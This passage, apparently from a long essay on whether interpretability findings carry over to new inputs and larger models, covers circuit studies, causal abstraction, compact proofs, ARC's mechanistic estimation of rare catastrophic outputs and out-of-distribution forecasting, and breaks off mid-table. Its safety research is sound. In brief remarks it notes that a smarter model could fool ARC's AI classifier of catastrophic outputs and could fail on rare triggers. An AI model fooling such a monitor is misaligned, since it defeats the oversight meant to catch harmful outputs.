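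Another reason to doubt the single heads in Qwen2.5 is that, in the two larger models, the most important head for names and the most important head for facts were both in the first layer. Removing something that early may damage the model's general handling of text, much as removing one transistor from a chip can stop every game it runs. Venkatesh checked that removing heads from other layers did less harm, but this doesn't show that the first-layer heads are specific to either task.

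### The distance to current models

The evidence for the algorithm that Tigges and colleagues followed covers models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, an 18-fold range. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, but Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, of which it uses about 32 billion on each token. It has about 360 times as many total weights as the largest model in which Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits, and it was trained on about 50 times as much text. The Chinchilla study examined a model with 70 billion weights, but it covered only that model and explained the relevant heads only in part.

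Researchers have traced features in much more capable models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those studies show that the methods still produce results at that scale, but each covers only one model, so they don't test whether a small model's circuit would have predicted their findings.

Developers have extrapolated some behavioral trends much further than any of these circuit studies attempted. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately forecast how well the finished model would predict text by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. But that forecast was for an average over a great deal of text, and performance on single tasks can be less regular. In the Pythia family, medium-sized models learned the task with Mary and John faster than the smallest ones, but the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned it only about as fast as the 160-million-weight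 model. Extending the trend from the smaller models would therefore have given the wrong forecast for these larger ones.

Because the gap is so wide, failures within the tested range are more informative than successes. The importance of induction heads changed between 70 million and a few billion weights, which is enough to reject the assumption that a mechanism keeps its role as models grow. The algorithm for Mary and John stayed stable across an 18-fold range of sizes, but that is weaker evidence about a model hundreds of times larger, especially one with a different architecture and much more fine-tuning. Researchers can still use the algorithm to identify which heads to look for in the larger model, then intervene on those heads to test whether they have the same function.

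## Which level of description carries over to new cases

Researchers can describe the circuit for the Mary and John sentences as a list of attention heads, a set of head types, or a three-step algorithm. Mostly the same experiments support all three descriptions, but each leads to different predictions about a new prompt or a retrained network. Whether a mechanistic explanation extrapolates therefore depends partly on which description researchers apply to the new case.

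### Equal evidence, rival predictions

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman showed how general this problem is by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if somebody examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

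Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject the word, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. "Bleen" is defined like "grue", but with blue and green swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman proposed that we favor "entrenched" words, meaning those people have already used in many successful predictions.

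The same thing can happen with an attention head. Suppose a researcher tests one on 500 sentences like the one about Mary and John, and it copies a name to the output every time. Two descriptions fit all 500 results:

- This head copies names.
- This head copies names in prompts like these, and lowers the scores of names everywhere else.

Testing more sentences of the same kind would not help the researcher choose between these descriptions. The researcher could claim only that "this head copies names in prompts like these", but could not use that claim to predict what the head does in a new regime.

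Unlike emeralds, parts of networks sometimes do fit a grue-like description better than a simple one. For example, the truth probes reversed on statements containing "not", so "indicates truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones" was more accurate than "indicates truth", even though it sounds like one of Goodman's inventions. Entrenchment doesn't help much, because interpretability researchers have used most of their vocabulary for only a few years. Even "induction head", which has one of the better records, is misleading about what these heads contribute to the Mary and John sentences.

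Another option is to prefer the simpler description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish an explanation's accuracy on the data used to build it from its "fruitfulness", which is its accuracy on data that were not available then. They call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures its complexity. Adding "and lowers the scores of names everywhere else" makes the description longer without improving its fit, so the score falls. But a language with one short word for the odd behavior would reverse the ranking, which is Goodman's point again. The score also counts only data the researcher already has. Using it to choose a prediction means betting that the network is as simple on untried inputs as on familiar ones.

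### Levels and stability

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows and how it represents information, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. For the networks that do clock arithmetic, "gives the remainder after division by 59" belongs to the computational level. "Adds the angles" and "averages the points" are rival accounts at the algorithmic level, and a list of neurons and weights belongs to the implementational level. Behavioral evidence can establish what a network computes on the tested inputs, so mechanistic evidence makes its distinctive contribution at the other two levels.

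*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against looking for one correct level. Biologists treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event in some explanations, and in others explain it through the opening and closing of ion channels. The paper argues that the most useful way to divide a network into parts depends on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception.

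Stability, as the philosopher James Woodward uses the term, is a useful measure for extrapolation. It is the extent to which a causal claim keeps holding when circumstances not mentioned in the claim change. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) explain this in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* with a hypothetical gene that makes its carriers take risks. The claim that the gene causes bungee jumping holds only for carriers who can afford to jump and live near somewhere that offers it, while the claim that it causes risk-taking holds wherever there is some risk to take. The coarser claim is more stable but predicts less, since it doesn't predict whether a carrier will bungee jump or drive too fast.

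A more specific claim can also be more stable. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" fails for people whose cholesterol is mostly the high-density kind, which is largely harmless. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" avoids this problem. Blanchard and colleagues call this advantage guidance, because the claim states a condition that the effect requires, and distinguish it from the breadth of the claim about risk-taking, which holds in more circumstances.

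A researcher can repair a failed claim about a circuit by making it broader, for example by replacing "head 3 in layer 4" with "some head", or by adding a condition. Adding "when the options are labeled A to D" to the claim about Chinchilla's answer-letter heads gives more guidance. Such a condition resembles the date in the definition of "grue", so it is worth adding only if independent evidence shows that it matters. Doctors have such evidence about the two kinds of cholesterol, and the tests with other labels provided it for Chinchilla.

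A description can be too broad to be informative. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that criteria like Woodward's can favor explanations at so high a level that they are "virtually vacuous". For example, "something in the network produces the right name" would remain true after almost any retraining, but it doesn't explain how the network produces the name. A coarse description is more useful if, once the coarse description of a case is fixed, the finer details make no further difference to the outcome. Researchers can test this in a network by swapping those details and checking whether the output changes.

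### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction makes this test precise. A high-level causal model consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from others. A map specifies which activations correspond to each variable and how to translate their values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the map covers,

τ(network's run under i) = algorithm's run under ω(i)

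Here ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, the swaps between runs described earlier.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task from psychology. A child sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. S₁ records whether the objects in the first pair match, and S₂ records the same for the second pair. The algorithm answers "yes" when S₁ and S₂ are equal.

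The following small network, adapted from theirs, receives four inputs that are each 0 or 1. It first computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The gap in the first pair is p = h₁ + h₂, and the gap in the second is q = h₃ + h₄. The output is

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the network's answer is "yes" when y is zero. The map translates h₁ and h₂ into S₁, which is "match" if they are equal, and does the same with h₃ and h₄ for S₂. The table shows two ordinary runs and two interchange interventions, which copy h₁ and h₂ from a run on the input 1, 0, 0, 0.

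| Input | Intervention | p | q | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Copy h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | None | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | Copy h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

There are 16 possible inputs, so a researcher can copy h₁ and h₂ between 256 ordered pairs of inputs. The network and the algorithm give the same answer for every pair. A wrong map fails this test. For example, suppose the researcher thinks h₁ alone carries S₁, and copies both from a run on 0, 0, 0, 0 into a run on 0, 1, 0, 0. The algorithm's answer changes to "yes", but the network's stays "no" because h₁ is zero in both runs.

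The network makes mistakes on some inputs that contain numbers other than 0 and 1. Neither pair matches in 0, 1, 0, 100 or in 0, 1, 0, 300, so the correct output for both is "yes". The network outputs "yes" for the first, but for the second y is 1.01 and it outputs "no". It makes this mistake whenever neither pair matches and one gap is more than 199 times the other. A second network with 0.9 in place of 0.99 would pass the same 256 tests but start making mistakes at a ratio of 19.

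The algorithm describes both networks over a wide range of new inputs, but doesn't show where it will stop working. The formula containing 0.99 predicts every mistake the first network makes, but gives the wrong limit for the second. Further training could change which description is better. If developers trained the first network on its mistakes and 0.99 rose to 0.999, the limit would move to 1,999. The algorithm would then be right about more inputs, and the old formula would no longer describe the network. Geiger and colleagues make the related point that if a network only nearly follows an algorithm, and something treats its departures from that algorithm as errors to correct, the simpler algorithm may explain more than an exact description that includes them.

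### Native vehicles

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. A network trained on the pairs task matched the algorithm only after researchers rotated the coordinates of a layer's activations. It matters which maps researchers allow, because the earlier proof shows that unrestricted maps can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

Geiger and colleagues argue that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. If we only want to explain one fixed behavior of one network at one time, any map that lets us control the network is enough. But we usually want to know what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried or after more training. Suppose the network has learned the pairs task with shapes and faces, and we show it arrows. The algorithm predicts the right answer only if the network represents whether the arrows match in the same place it used for the faces.

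Geiger and colleagues ask whether the algorithm's variables correspond to vehicles native to the system. Williams and colleagues use "vehicle" to mean the internal state that carries information, as opposed to what the information is about. Geiger and colleagues think the algorithm is likely to predict new cases well if its vehicles are native to how the network works, but see little hope of prediction if they are foreign to it.

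Their example of a foreign vehicle is a system with one part that checks whether the first pair matches and another that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Nothing in it checks the second pair. A researcher can still recover S₂ by comparing the two parts' values, because the second pair matches exactly when those values are equal. With complicated enough interventions, the algorithm fits this system perfectly. But if the second pair were arrows, S₂ would be in the right state only if the system had separately learned the final answers for arrows.

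Some evidence supports the argument. As it implies, flexible maps matched language models with random weights but then failed on new names. Geiger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behavior on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

Other results show that the link does not always hold. The direction in GPT-2's MLP that worked through a dormant pathway is as clear a case of a foreign vehicle as any, yet patching it had the intended effect on new names and sentence templates. Chinchilla's answer-letter heads are real components, and researchers found them without a flexible map, but the short description of them still failed to carry over.

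It is also unclear how to recognize a native vehicle in advance. If we call a vehicle native only after seeing it work on new inputs, the argument is circular. Requiring linear maps does not solve this, because some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store a symbol's identity in the direction of their activations and its position in the magnitude. Without testing in the new regime, researchers can still check whether the same kind of map also fits a network with random weights, and whether patching the whole component has an effect similar to patching the chosen direction. These checks can rule out some foreign vehicles, but a description that passes both may still fail to extrapolate.

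### What it means for two networks to share a circuit

A map connects an algorithm to one network, so to extend a claim to another network, researchers also need to say what the two networks have in common. Trott lists five ways circuits in different models might correspond, and measures two of them for heads that attend to the previous token.

| Correspondence | What the circuits share | Result for previous-token heads |
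|---|---|---|
| Functional | Their parts do the same job | Not tested |
| Developmental | They appear at similar points in training | Highly regular |
| Positional | They are in similar layers | Much less regular |
| Relational | Their parts interact with other parts in similar ways | Not tested |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations | Not tested |

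Trott ran the 36 Pythia networks, which had 14 million to 410 million weights, on ten stories at 16 points in training and computed how much attention each head gives, on average, to the preceding token:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the one before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. In nearly every network, the highest R rose sharply around training step 1,000 of 143,000, after about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the networks accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger networks, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

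In the smallest model, the heads usually formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they tended somewhat to form in the middle layers, but with little consistency.

The 95% measures how well the curve fits these networks, not how well it would predict a new one. Attention to the previous token starts low and ends high in all of them, which makes a good fit easier to get. Most of the checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, so the study provides less evidence about timing after that. Because Trott measured where heads attend and not what they do to the output, the result supports predicting that a head with this attention pattern will appear at about the same time in a new network, but not that it will play the same part in the model's answers.

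Coarser claims about where a component sits in the network may carry over better to new cases. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that heads attending overwhelmingly to the first token of a text are widespread in models with more than about 100 million weights, but it found none in the first two layers of any model tested, at any checkpoint sampled. Researchers can use this broad pattern to narrow their search for such heads.

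Comparing wiring diagrams can also mislead a researcher. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy repeated sequences, varying how common the tokens were, and found 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. Yet connections found with only one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million weights, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also worked between common and rare tokens.

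To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations had shown that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this. Their results complement those of Rai and colleagues, who found circuits that shared most of their connections but did not work on each other's prompts. The similarity of two circuit diagrams is not a reliable sign of whether a mechanism carries over, so researchers have to test transfer directly. Makou and colleagues did not look for differences within a single component, where the networks might still use different features for common and rare tokens.

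Exact counts can also be fragile. *The price of knowing how a network computes* defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of parts that carry the answer on more than a chosen share of inputs. One recurrent network solved its task almost perfectly at two checkpoints, but its circuit size fell from four units to three between them because the best set of three units crossed the 90% threshold. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the claim "this circuit has four parts" false even when the mechanism has hardly changed.

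### One circuit at three levels

The circuit for the Mary and John sentences is the best case for comparing levels, because researchers have studied it in many new settings. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) adds evidence from six models: three sizes of GPT-2, plus Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. It used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name appears a second time. In each model it found a small set of directions in the activations, called a core. Intervening on the core reversed the model's answer, but intervening on the single direction along which the activations varied most did not.

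A core taken only from the position of the repeated name matched the model's own choice on 95% to 100% of prompts. The average difference between paired prompts predicted the answer just as well, but changing it did not reliably change the answer. So all six models seem to represent which name is repeated in a compact form that affects the output. This fits the step of the algorithm that discards repeated names, but it doesn't show that the models carry out the remaining steps in the same way.

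None of the three descriptions in the table held up under every change. On new sentences, the list of heads did best, with Nainani and colleagues finding all 26 heads again, and the algorithm did worst. When the weights changed, the order was roughly reversed.

A purely behavioral description, "the model gives the right name", also carried over well. It held across random seeds and through the changes in training that moved functions between heads. It did worse on sentences that repeat both names, where the algorithm gave some reason to expect problems.

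| New regime | Named heads | Head types | Three-step algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that repeat both names | Yes, with extra connections | Mostly | No |
| Fine-tuning | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Different points in training | No, some heads swapped roles | Yes, once the circuit had formed | In outline |
| New random seed | No, one to five heads carried the answer | Not tested | Not tested |
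| Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion weights | Does not apply | Mostly | In outline |
| Other model families | Does not apply | Mostly, from GPT-2 to Pythia | Evidence for one step, in six models |

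## Conclusions drawn from the weights alone

The parity objection is based on researchers' dependence on samples, so it would not apply if they could use the weights alone to derive a statement about every input.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derived such statements for a very simple task. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the networks answer 99.92% of them correctly on average.

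Researchers examined the weight matrices of one network with ordinary interpretability methods and found that its head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Measurements on the other networks fitted this account. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. On the input 10, 20, 31, 30, it therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 31, 23% to 30 and almost none to the rest.

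Each of their proofs combines a program that computes a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the researchers' explanation is wrong, but the guaranteed accuracy would then be low.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, and an average can't be worse than the worst thing in it. For example, if the network is right on every input made from 40, a final 20 and copies of 5, and on every such input with copies of 12 instead of 5, it must also be right on the input 5, 12, 40, 20. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000. Even shorter proofs check only pairs, but they rely on more of the explanation,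 for example that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Checks pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Checks pairs, with cruder handling of leftover terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

Proofs of this kind save more computation as the input gets longer. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers, a task with about 10³⁶ possible inputs. Testing every input would take roughly 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof that checks combinations of three took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

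Someone who only wanted to know the accuracy would do better with a random sample. A tester who ran 3,000 random inputs and saw two errors could be 95% confident that the accuracy was at least 99.7%. But as with the 300 trials described earlier, that figure applies only to inputs from the same source. The proof that checks combinations of three establishes which inputs the network must get right, however often a new source produces them. It gives no assurance about the other 4.7% of inputs, which a new source might produce much more often.

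### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

An explanation leaves out small terms in the network's arithmetic, but a proof has to account for them. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and the explanation omits 100 terms that each add 0.1 to that lead or subtract 0.1 from it. If their signs are effectively random, the terms typically add up to about 1 point in either direction, too little to change the answer. But a proof can't rely on the signs being random. Unless someone can show how the terms combine, it has to allow for the worst case, a loss of 10 points, and so can't guarantee the answer.

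Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the matrices, or tables of weights, that determine where the head attends. The error was small when they multiplied the matrices together and then simplified the result. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across the layers of a network.

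Knowing more about the mechanism can recover some of the loss. Suppose one part of a score is y and another is −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the worst case of each part gives −10, because the two worst cases occur at different values of y. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by averaging the second part for each y and moving that average into the first. In the table, this raises the guarantee based on pairs from 34.9% to 70.2%.

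Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were higher for networks whose attention more closely matched the simplified description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods. Researchers graded the rival accounts of networks that compose rearrangements of cards in this way.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that arguments about the typical case might avoid the buildup of worst-case errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has pursued this idea. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of compute.

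ARC is mainly interested in rare disasters. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A tester could roughly estimate the three rates from about three million runs, but would need about 10¹⁸ runs to expect to see one catastrophe.

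ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure without generalizing from examples. Suppose a rough analysis puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on the sample would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its figure for those 100 inputs and keep 0 for the rest until the network's structure justified a change. This definition is a strict reply to the parity objection because it rules out generalizing from observed inputs to unobserved ones.

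ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that would allow a mechanistic estimator to match sampling. People might not be able to understand this explanation, unlike the accounts of circuits in earlier sections, which researchers wrote for people to read. ARC's estimates can also be wrong when quantities that the method treats as independent are related.

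### Rare outputs of small language models

An early test counted against the structural approach. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a particular next token when given eight kinds of random text. The tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use 65,536 model runs, while the true values came from about 4.3 billion.

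Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a source that makes the rare output more likely and then corrects for the change. If the new source makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each appearance of that input counts for a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton built these sources using gradients, which measure how the token's score responds to changes in the input, so these two methods are not purely behavioral.

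The better of the other two methods extrapolates from activations. It splits each run's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, which yields billions of artificial combinations. Suppose the rare output requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is that large in one run in 10,000. Among 65,536 runs, six or seven would have a large first part and about as many would have a large second part, but probably none would have both. The combinations would still give an estimate of about one in 100 million, which is correct if the two parts are independent.

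Importance sampling was the most accurate in these tests, followed by the recombination method, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't need to find an example of the rare output. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone could estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

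*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate, because parts of the activations can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of score levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. Six levels with a one-in-ten chance each, for example, would give one in a million.

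### Random networks and a contest

The structural approach did much better on networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks made only of MLP layers, whose inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers. A neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of these inputs. The sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ equal to the length of the neuron's list of weights. If the neuron outputs the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise, its average output is exactly

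σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

The method finds this without running the network. In later layers the sums are no longer exactly normally distributed, so the method also tracks how neurons vary together, in groups of up to K, and ignores more complicated relationships.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε in a network with n neurons per layer, because each run takes about n² steps. Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² when the network is wide and ε is small enough. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions.

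In experiments on networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, their best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had a tenth to a hundredth. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in networks with four hidden layers. For probabilities near one in 570,000, their typical error was below 30%, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Plain sampling with that much computation would almost always have produced no such outputs.

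In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate the average activations of random networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Contestants could use sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely.

The published entries in the first phase, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, did not support this. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), the contestant jamesrahenry reports that the best published estimator without sampling had about eight times the squared error of a method that runs the network at carefully spaced points. That estimator still had 48% less error than the most detailed version of ARC's method, with roughly a two-hundredth of the computation. The organizers removed two entries whose much better scores no published technique could explain.

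*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator* (skibidi toilet, 2026) describes another contestant's entry, which uses 66,048 spaced points. Its squared error was 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Even with three times the full budget, ARC's method had an error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 28 times as large.

The successful entries used the networks' internal structure. This entry computes the first layer's averages exactly from the weights and skips neurons that seldom activate. Doubling the input to these networks also doubles the output, so the entry only needs to sample the input's direction. The first phase is therefore evidence that knowing a network's structure makes sampling more efficient, and also evidence against replacing sampling entirely at this depth.

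According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with entries due by 17 October 2026. This shape should suit ARC's method better. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L layers of n neurons, and L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If K is 3, the limit is 512 times lower. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes three-quarters of its estimate from the structural method and a quarter from sampling. This fits Nanda's argument for using mechanistic and behavioral evidence together.

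These random networks are untrained. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require access to their training history, because training selects weights that work together in ways random weights do not. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. In 2026, ARC set out a longer-term plan to describe a model's algorithms as the model learns them, estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, and train it until that estimate is acceptably small.

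### Splitting up the weights

Sparse autoencoders split up activations, which exist only while a network is running. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights, so it might seem to need no data. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for the pieces:

1. They add up to the original weights.
2. Researchers can remove the pieces that are inactive on an input, in any combination, without changing the output.
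3. Each piece is as simple as possible.
4. Each input activates as few pieces as possible.

Two of these requirements refer to inputs, and they are needed because the same weights can be split in many ways. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x and y, and passes both on unchanged. It can be split into a piece that passes on x and a piece that passes on y. It can also be split into a piece that sends (x + y)/2 to both outputs and a piece that sends (x − y)/2 to the first output and (y − x)/2 to the second. Both pairs add up to the same layer. If, on every input, at least one of the numbers is zero, the first pair needs only one piece per input, while the second usually needs both. If the two numbers are always equal or opposite, the reverse is true. Which split is better therefore depends on the data the layer receives and can't be determined from the weights alone.

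In practice, researchers train a second network to predict which pieces each input needs. Its predictions for an unfamiliar kind of input are extrapolations too. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative that also requires data, because it uses gradients from individual examples to look for directions in the weights.

A sparse autoencoder leaves part of the activations unexplained, and that part may matter more on new inputs. Decomposing the weights avoids this problem because the components add up to the original weights, so keeping all of them reproduces the network's output on any input. An explanation that ignores some components could still fail on inputs where they matter.

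The method's memory and computing demands have limited its use so far. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the earlier approach used a lot of memory because each piece was as large as the full set of weights. Simpler pieces allowed researchers to decompose a four-layer transformer with 28 million weights, excluding those that represent tokens. The targeted version saves more computation by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data, so its results depend even more on that choice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that pieces with all the desired properties would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but the example with two numbers suggests limiting that claim to the range of inputs used.

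### What a proof about every input leaves open

A proof requires an exact statement of what the network should do. "Output the largest number" is exact, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer. ARC's plan would use another AI system to classify outputs as catastrophic, and ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool the classifier. Even a perfect proof would then show only how the classifier labels the network's outputs, not whether they are harmful.

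A guarantee of average accuracy also requires a choice of inputs to average over. Gross and colleagues gave every sequence of numbers equal weight, but nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that a chatbot will receive. A model with high average accuracy could also still fail on a rare trigger. A proof that a model never gives a certain kind of answer would rule out triggers for that answer, but for current language models the claim may be false, since people keep finding jailbreaks.

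The networks in the proofs have about 8,300 weights each, while Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion. A proof that checks every combination of three tokens would have to cover 10¹⁵ combinations for a vocabulary of 100,000, before accounting for more layers. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach can scale, and think the answer depends largely on whether researchers can understand larger models faithfully.

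AI systems may do some of this work. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly because ARC can now state some of its core problems as scores to improve. An AI system that writes proofs well could find arguments that people would miss, but if the leftover errors have no short explanation, a tight guarantee will still need a long proof.

Changing the weights invalidates the guaranteed figure, but not necessarily the method of proof. The mathematical argument covers any weights in a network of the same design, so a researcher can run the program again after further training. Gross and colleagues ran it on all 151 networks. If training had replaced the mechanism, the guarantee would probably fall, a sign that the old explanation no longer fits. A lower figure would not show whether the network had become less accurate or was getting the right answers in a different way.

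## Forecasting errors and generalization rules from internal evidence

Proofs from the weights cover only very small networks, so for larger ones researchers have to make forecasts and check them. Four studies come close to the two-team contest proposed earlier. In each, researchers used a network's internals to forecast its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, then scored the forecast. The studies differ greatly in how well someone could have forecast that behavior without looking inside the network.

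### Testing whether a variable still does its job

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether a language model's answer to a new prompt is right. They assumed that a model that reliably answers familiar prompts uses a systematic method, and that its answer to a new prompt is more likely to be right if it uses the same method.

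Their main technique is counterfactual simulation. In the task with Mary and John, the proposed algorithm records whether the name that appears only once came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. The technique works as follows:

1. Use prompts that the model answers correctly to locate the activations that hold "first" or "second".
2. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and those activations. Suppose the prompt gives the names of the poets Li Bai and Du Fu in Chinese, and the model answers "Li Bai", who came first.
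3. Insert the recorded activations while the model runs on a familiar prompt, such as the one about Mary and John.
4. Check whether the model now answers "Mary", the name that came first there.
5. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The more often the check succeeds, the more likely the answer "Li Bai" is to be right.

The swaps are ordinary interchange interventions, used here to test the new prompt rather than the algorithm. If the model guessed or reached its answer another way, the inserted activations should not have the expected effect.

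This check would miss the error of a model that wrongly stored "second" and answered "Du Fu", because its activations and its answer agree. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected position to come from the new prompt, which would catch the error. But anyone who knows which name appears only once already knows the right answer, so the scores on this task warrant some caution.

Value probing uses the same activations but requires less compute. A researcher trains a probe on familiar prompts to tell "first" from "second", then applies it to the new prompt. The score is the probability the probe assigns to the more likely value. A score of 0.98 suggests that the activations clearly represent one value, while 0.55 suggests that they lie between the two and the model's answer may be wrong.

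Huang and colleagues tested both techniques on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using five tasks, with two changes to each task's prompts. The tasks were the names task, judging whether a price lay within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction not to reveal anything about Harry Potter. The main baseline was the model's confidence, the average log probability of the tokens in its answer. They also trained ordinary probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones.

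The table gives AUC-ROC scores for seven of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues computed confidence in four ways, and each row shows the highest of the four confidence scores. This favors confidence, because the best way for each row was chosen after the results were known.

| Change to the prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
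| Prices: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
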